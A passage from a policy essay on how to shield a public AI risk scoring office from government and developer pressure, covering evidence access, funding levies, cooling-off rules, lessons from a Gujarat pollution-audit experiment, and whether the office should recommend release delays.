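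| The government's move | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the head | Removal for cause, a consent veto over dismissals and appointments, and a holdover rule | The head may resign under pressure |
| Cut the office's funds | A protected budget that does not need a yearly vote | A majority can change the law, as Hungary's did |
| Classify the report | A duty to publish the score by a fixed date, with outside review of anything withheld | Some evidence really is dangerous |
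| Narrow the mandate | A mandate in statute, with freedom to start studies | Definitions and thresholds can narrow it quietly |

Classification is a much bigger problem for an AI risk scoring office than for a fiscal council. A cost estimate for a tax cut seldom contains anything secret, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may well do. A government could use the real danger of publishing such secrets as a reason to withhold the whole report.

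The law could prevent this by separating the score from the sensitive details. Neither a figure of 1 in 500 nor a statement that 5% of misuse attempts get past the safeguards helps anyone build a weapon. The office could always publish its score, the range of uncertainty and its main reasons in general terms, and send the rest to legislators with security clearance. A judge or an independent panel could settle disputes over redactions, within a deadline short enough for the report to appear before the release.

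The FRONTIER Act shows how details in a statute can narrow a mandate. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an office that used the definition could not score the risks of much government use. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers it covers. The official would have to consider which developers present catastrophic risk. If the official raised the thresholds, a developer just above the old ones could escape the rules without a vote in Congress.

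### Getting evidence from a private company

Access rights like those of fiscal councils would do little to help an AI risk scoring office get information from a developer, because they generally apply to government bodies, and legislators cannot punish a private company by cutting its budget.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies control evaluations by controlling the evidence. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which a tester can only send questions to a model and read the answers.

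In the invented case, the developer could refuse to let the office test the model's safeguards. The office would then have to guess the share of attempts that get past them. If it used the developer's figure of 1% and kept its other two estimates, its risk score would fall by four fifths, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500.

The developer could achieve the same result by sending selected evidence. Suppose it gives the office the results of 1,000 routine attacks on its safeguards, of which 10 succeeded, but leaves out 200 attacks by experts, of which 50 succeeded. The success rate in the first set is 1%, as the developer says, but the rate across all 1,200 attacks is 5%.

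A right to request documents would not help the office obtain files it did not know existed. The law should require developers to send all relevant test results, misuse records and incident reports automatically, well before a release. A senior executive could sign a statement that the evidence is complete, and face personal penalties if the statement is false. The office would also need to run its own tests and interview the developers' staff in private.

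Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors choose their own measures and check that the version they test is the version the developer deploys. They also recommend that developers not train a model on the test questions, because that would make it look safer than it is.

Fines for refusal have to be large to have any effect. The Illinois audit law sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost the same developer $600 million. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed penalties that would be linked to global revenue and grow with repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reported.

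Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. In the invented case, the law could require the office to assume that 10% of attempts get past any safeguards it cannot test. The office's score would then be 1 in 250, so the developer would get a better score by letting the office measure the true rate of 5%. The office would have to label the 10% figure as an assumption, and the developer should be able to challenge it before a neutral body.

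An adverse inference gives a developer reason to disclose only if its true rate is better than the assumed one. A developer that knew its true rate was 30% would accept an assumed rate of 10%. The developers with the worst safeguards therefore have the most reason to refuse, so compulsory access and heavy fines are still necessary.

To protect companies' legitimate secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would also keep the office from collecting several developers' secrets in one place, which would attract thieves and foreign spies. But a developer could watch what the assessors looked at and guess what they suspected. Copying less sensitive records to the office's own computers would give the developer fewer clues.

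### Lawsuits, job offers and lobbying

If the developer could not withhold the evidence, it might threaten to sue over the report, claiming the office had revealed trade secrets or damaged its business. Even a weak case could delay publication until after the release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier research in which evaluators risked legal threats as well as loss of access. That research called for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

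A federal draft from June 2026 would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers and give them a liability shield, according to IAPP, a privacy association. A shield for the office should not cover an analyst who leaks secrets or knowingly publishes a false figure. The law could also bar courts from blocking a score before publication but let the developer sue afterwards.

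In return, the developer should get a fair hearing. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded. The office could print the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 next to its own estimate of 1 in 500 and explain the difference line by line, but it should not negotiate the final figure.

A developer's job offers could be harder for the office to resist than its legal pressure. Analysts who can test advanced models are scarce, and a developer can pay them far more than a public office can. An analyst who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. If a developer hired five of the office's best analysts after a harsh report, the office's next report would also be weaker.

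Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI developers and auditors. Under California's new law, from 2029 an audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the matter under audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The law restricts moves from auditor to developer only during the audit.

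Long cooling-off periods could make recruitment even harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in evaluating advanced AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. They suggest using recent developer employees as narrow technical subcontractors instead of lead auditors. A public office could also pay departing analysts during their cooling-off period. If 15 of its 100 analysts left each year and each received a full year's salary, the salary bill would rise by 15%. That is expensive, but probably better than letting analysts leave with no restriction on where they work next.

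Owning shares in an AI developer creates a similar conflict. Many experts own such shares, and employees who leave a private company may find theirs difficult to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit but let other experts take part if they disclose their holdings.

The developer's last option is to lobby the government to take steps the developer cannot, such as cutting the office's funds or replacing its head. Safeguards against government pressure therefore also protect the office from developers. Disclosing every meeting between developers and the government about the office would help outsiders notice a lobbying campaign.

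AI developers have differed on outside scrutiny. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry objected to the federal draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Anthropic's proposal would make testing and an independent evaluator compulsory. Supporting these measures does not mean that either company would welcome a public office that it could not choose and that published its own risk figures.

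### Proposals for private auditors

Most current proposals would rely on private auditors instead of a public scoring office. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to check developers' safety claims and examine whole companies, including how they use models internally. They define four levels of assurance. The first, the best of current practice, would be the baseline for all developers of advanced AI. The companies closest to the frontier would soon have to meet the second, which involves more access and less reliance on what the company says. An audit at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

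Those limits would apply to a public office too. Compulsory access would give it more documents than most evaluators get today, but legal powers cannot make up for a lack of reliable evaluation methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The office's estimate of 1 in 500 would be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and the office should state that uncertainty.

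*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants thought developers should produce the first risk model and outside evaluators should challenge or extend it with independent information. This division of work matches the invented case and saves the office from starting from nothing. Participants also warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

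Kalkar and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act would have verification organisations assess the largest developers every six months. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, which would partly offset any wish to please developers.

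But the bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if new technology had made an organisation's methods obsolete. A hostile official could claim that about almost any method in such a fast-changing field. Expert panels would advise on revocations, but the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill's definition of the post does not mention anyone else's consent. Assessors who are independent of developers might therefore still depend on a government appointee.

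Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks and the companies that build the models. They also want evaluations of AI products in actual use, and stress that a finding about one version should not automatically carry over to the next. This last point matters for a scoring office because a score of 1 in 500 could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Many of the people behind both proposals work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from more auditing, but they may still be right about the gaps.

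### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) draws on two years of work with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Highly polluting plants in the state had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

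Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a reformed system. It made four changes:

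- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not withhold payment.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

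Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report under the reformed system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed one, so the difference did not arise simply because the reform attracted more honest auditors.

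The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

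The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The researchers think each change supported the others. For example, a higher fee without checks might only have made dishonest auditors richer. They also warn that two years may have been too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

Engineers could measure a textile plant's emissions again ten days later, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. An office could still repeat parts of an assessment. If one team found that 5% of attacks got past a developer's safeguards, a second team could run a fresh set of attacks, and the office could reward accurate estimates of that rate.

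Random assignment would also be less useful because there are only a handful of large developers and very few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as one surely would at a company training advanced models. An office could assign its own teams and outside contractors to developers for two or three years and then rotate them, without giving the developers a say in either decision.

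### Making developers pay without giving them control

The results of the Gujarat experiment support separating auditors from the companies they assess. But the researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the results do not show whether a compulsory levy on those companies would work as well.

Brundage and colleagues mention levies, pools run by regulators, and payments by insurers or business customers, but don't recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how they perform. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate risk estimates, but only for losses they would have to pay. An insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost $5 billion or $500 billion.

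A small levy on the largest AI developers could fund a scoring office. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million, so $100 million a year is a reasonable guess for a scoring office. The FRONTIER Act's class of "very large" developers includes only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Five companies at that minimum would together spend nearly $17 billion a year, and a levy of 0.6% of that would cover the office's costs.

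The legislature should fix the office's budget for several years, raise it with wages and prices, and divide the cost among developers. If the office received a percentage of their revenue instead, it would earn more when releases succeeded and less when they were delayed. The tax authority should collect the money, so that a developer angry about a score could not withhold payment. A reserve worth a year's spending would help if a large payer failed or moved abroad.

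A levy removes the argument that the office costs taxpayers too much, which Hungary's government used against its fiscal council. It does not prevent a government from taking money out of the fund or changing the law. Developers might also claim that paying for the office entitles them to a say in its work, and the law should state that it does not.

### Ranking the safeguards

All these safeguards would be useful, but a legislature may be unwilling to pass them all. One way to rank them is to remove each in turn and ask what the others could still achieve.

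| Missing safeguard | What the office could still do | What the other safeguards could not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Test the public version and report that it could not verify the developer's figure | It would have to guess how well the safeguards work |
| Right to publish | Brief ministers in private | Legislators and the public might never learn of the dispute |
| Protected funding | Produce a few scores from evidence that developers must send | Analysts who left might take years to replace |
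| Secure appointment and removal | Publish evidence that exposes a biased score | A loyal head could avoid awkward studies for a whole term |
| Limits on advice | Almost everything | Some people might trust it less |

This suggests that an AI risk scoring office would most need access to information and the right to publish, followed by safeguards on funding, then on appointment and removal, and lastly limits on advice. It would need the information to produce more than a guess, and the right to publish to make its score known.

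The rival view is that protecting the head's appointment should come first, because the head decides how to use every other power. A loyal head could accept the developer's figures for the number of attempts and the chance of catastrophe, assume that 2% of attempts get past the safeguards, and arrive at a score of 1 in 5,000. Each assumption would be within the range of the two original estimates, and nobody would have refused access, cut the budget or suppressed a report.

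Several of the earlier cases support this view, including the rise in political appointments to central banks and Hungary's second fiscal council, which never used its veto. On the other hand, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics kept reporting weak job growth after President Trump dismissed its commissioner. But the Bureau counts jobs using an established survey, so its head has much less room for judgement than the head of a risk office would have.

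Which safeguards matter most depends on what the law makes the office publish. If it had to release all three numbers, the test results behind them and any dissent by its analysts, a loyal head would have to explain why the score assumed 2% when the office's own tests found 5%. If developers had to send evidence automatically, the head could not avoid an awkward finding by not requesting the evidence. These rules would limit the damage a bad head could do, whereas without access to the developer's files even an excellent head could not find the 50 successful attacks.

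Safeguards for access to evidence and publication should come first if the law requires evidence to be delivered automatically and the office to publish its reasoning in full. If the law only lets the head of the office request evidence and publish what seems appropriate, safeguards for the head's appointment should come first.

The case for ranking funding above appointment and removal is weaker. Funding might come first because a new head could correct a lenient score within months, while rebuilding a team could take years if developers were competing for the same specialists. But a head loyal to the government could approve many releases over a seven-year term, and some could be impossible to reverse. A government that can dismiss the head at will can also control the office without cutting its budget. Limiting removal to cause should therefore rank alongside protected funding, with the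 consent veto over appointments close behind.

After *Bowsher v. Synar* and *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American office may be unable to have both the power to fine developers and a head whom the President cannot dismiss. The adverse inference would be especially valuable to an office inside Congress because it changes only a published estimate. A separate agency could impose the fines.

### Whether the office should recommend a delay

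In the invented case, the office finds a risk of 1 in 500 shortly before the release. It could publish only the figure and leave the decision to others, or it could also recommend that the developer wait.

The main argument for recommending a delay is that few others would understand the finding in time. A minister may not know whether a risk of 1 in 500 is alarming, and the developer's staff will argue that it is not. Parliament can later reverse a bad tax cut that a fiscal council stayed silent about, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once the developer has let anyone download it. The Swedish council's advice on stimulus in 2009 also helped to establish its credibility, so recommendations do not always damage an office.

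But the office would have studied only the risks. Someone still has to weigh them against the model's possible benefits, such as faster medical research or better defence of computer networks. That is a political judgement, especially if the people who benefit are not the ones at risk. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that verification organisations should not decide for themselves which risks require regulators to act.

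Making recommendations would also make the office easier to attack, as it does for fiscal councils. If the office recommended a three-month delay that cost the developer $2 billion in sales, the developer's lawyers and lobbyists could argue that an unelected body was running industrial policy. The office might then be reluctant to lower its risk estimate when new evidence appeared.

The office could give decision-makers most of what they need by scoring the delay as an option. Suppose three more months of work would reduce the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 5% to 2%. If the office's other two estimates stayed the same, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,250. The office could publish both figures without saying which option the government should choose, much as the Congressional Budget Office scores alternative versions of a bill.

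The legislature could go further and set a limit, for example 1 in 1,000. The office would report that the immediate release exceeded the limit and the delayed one did not. A regulator would then decide, and would have to explain its reasons publicly if it allowed the immediate release. This would keep the choice with people who answer to voters, while making the score hard to ignore.

A limit would bring some of the problems of fiscal rules. A developer whose score was 1 in 950 would press hard for a small change in one assumption, just as chancellors care about small changes in a forecast when they have little headroom. If the regulator always followed the office's scores, they would come close to being decisions. Publishing the range of uncertainty would help a little by showing that 1 in 950 and 1 in 1,050 are practically the same estimate.

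On balance, the office should score delays but not recommend them, except in emergencies. If testing showed that a model was already helping someone prepare an attack, the office should have a legal duty to warn the regulator immediately and say what would stop it, rather than wait to publish a neutral list of options.
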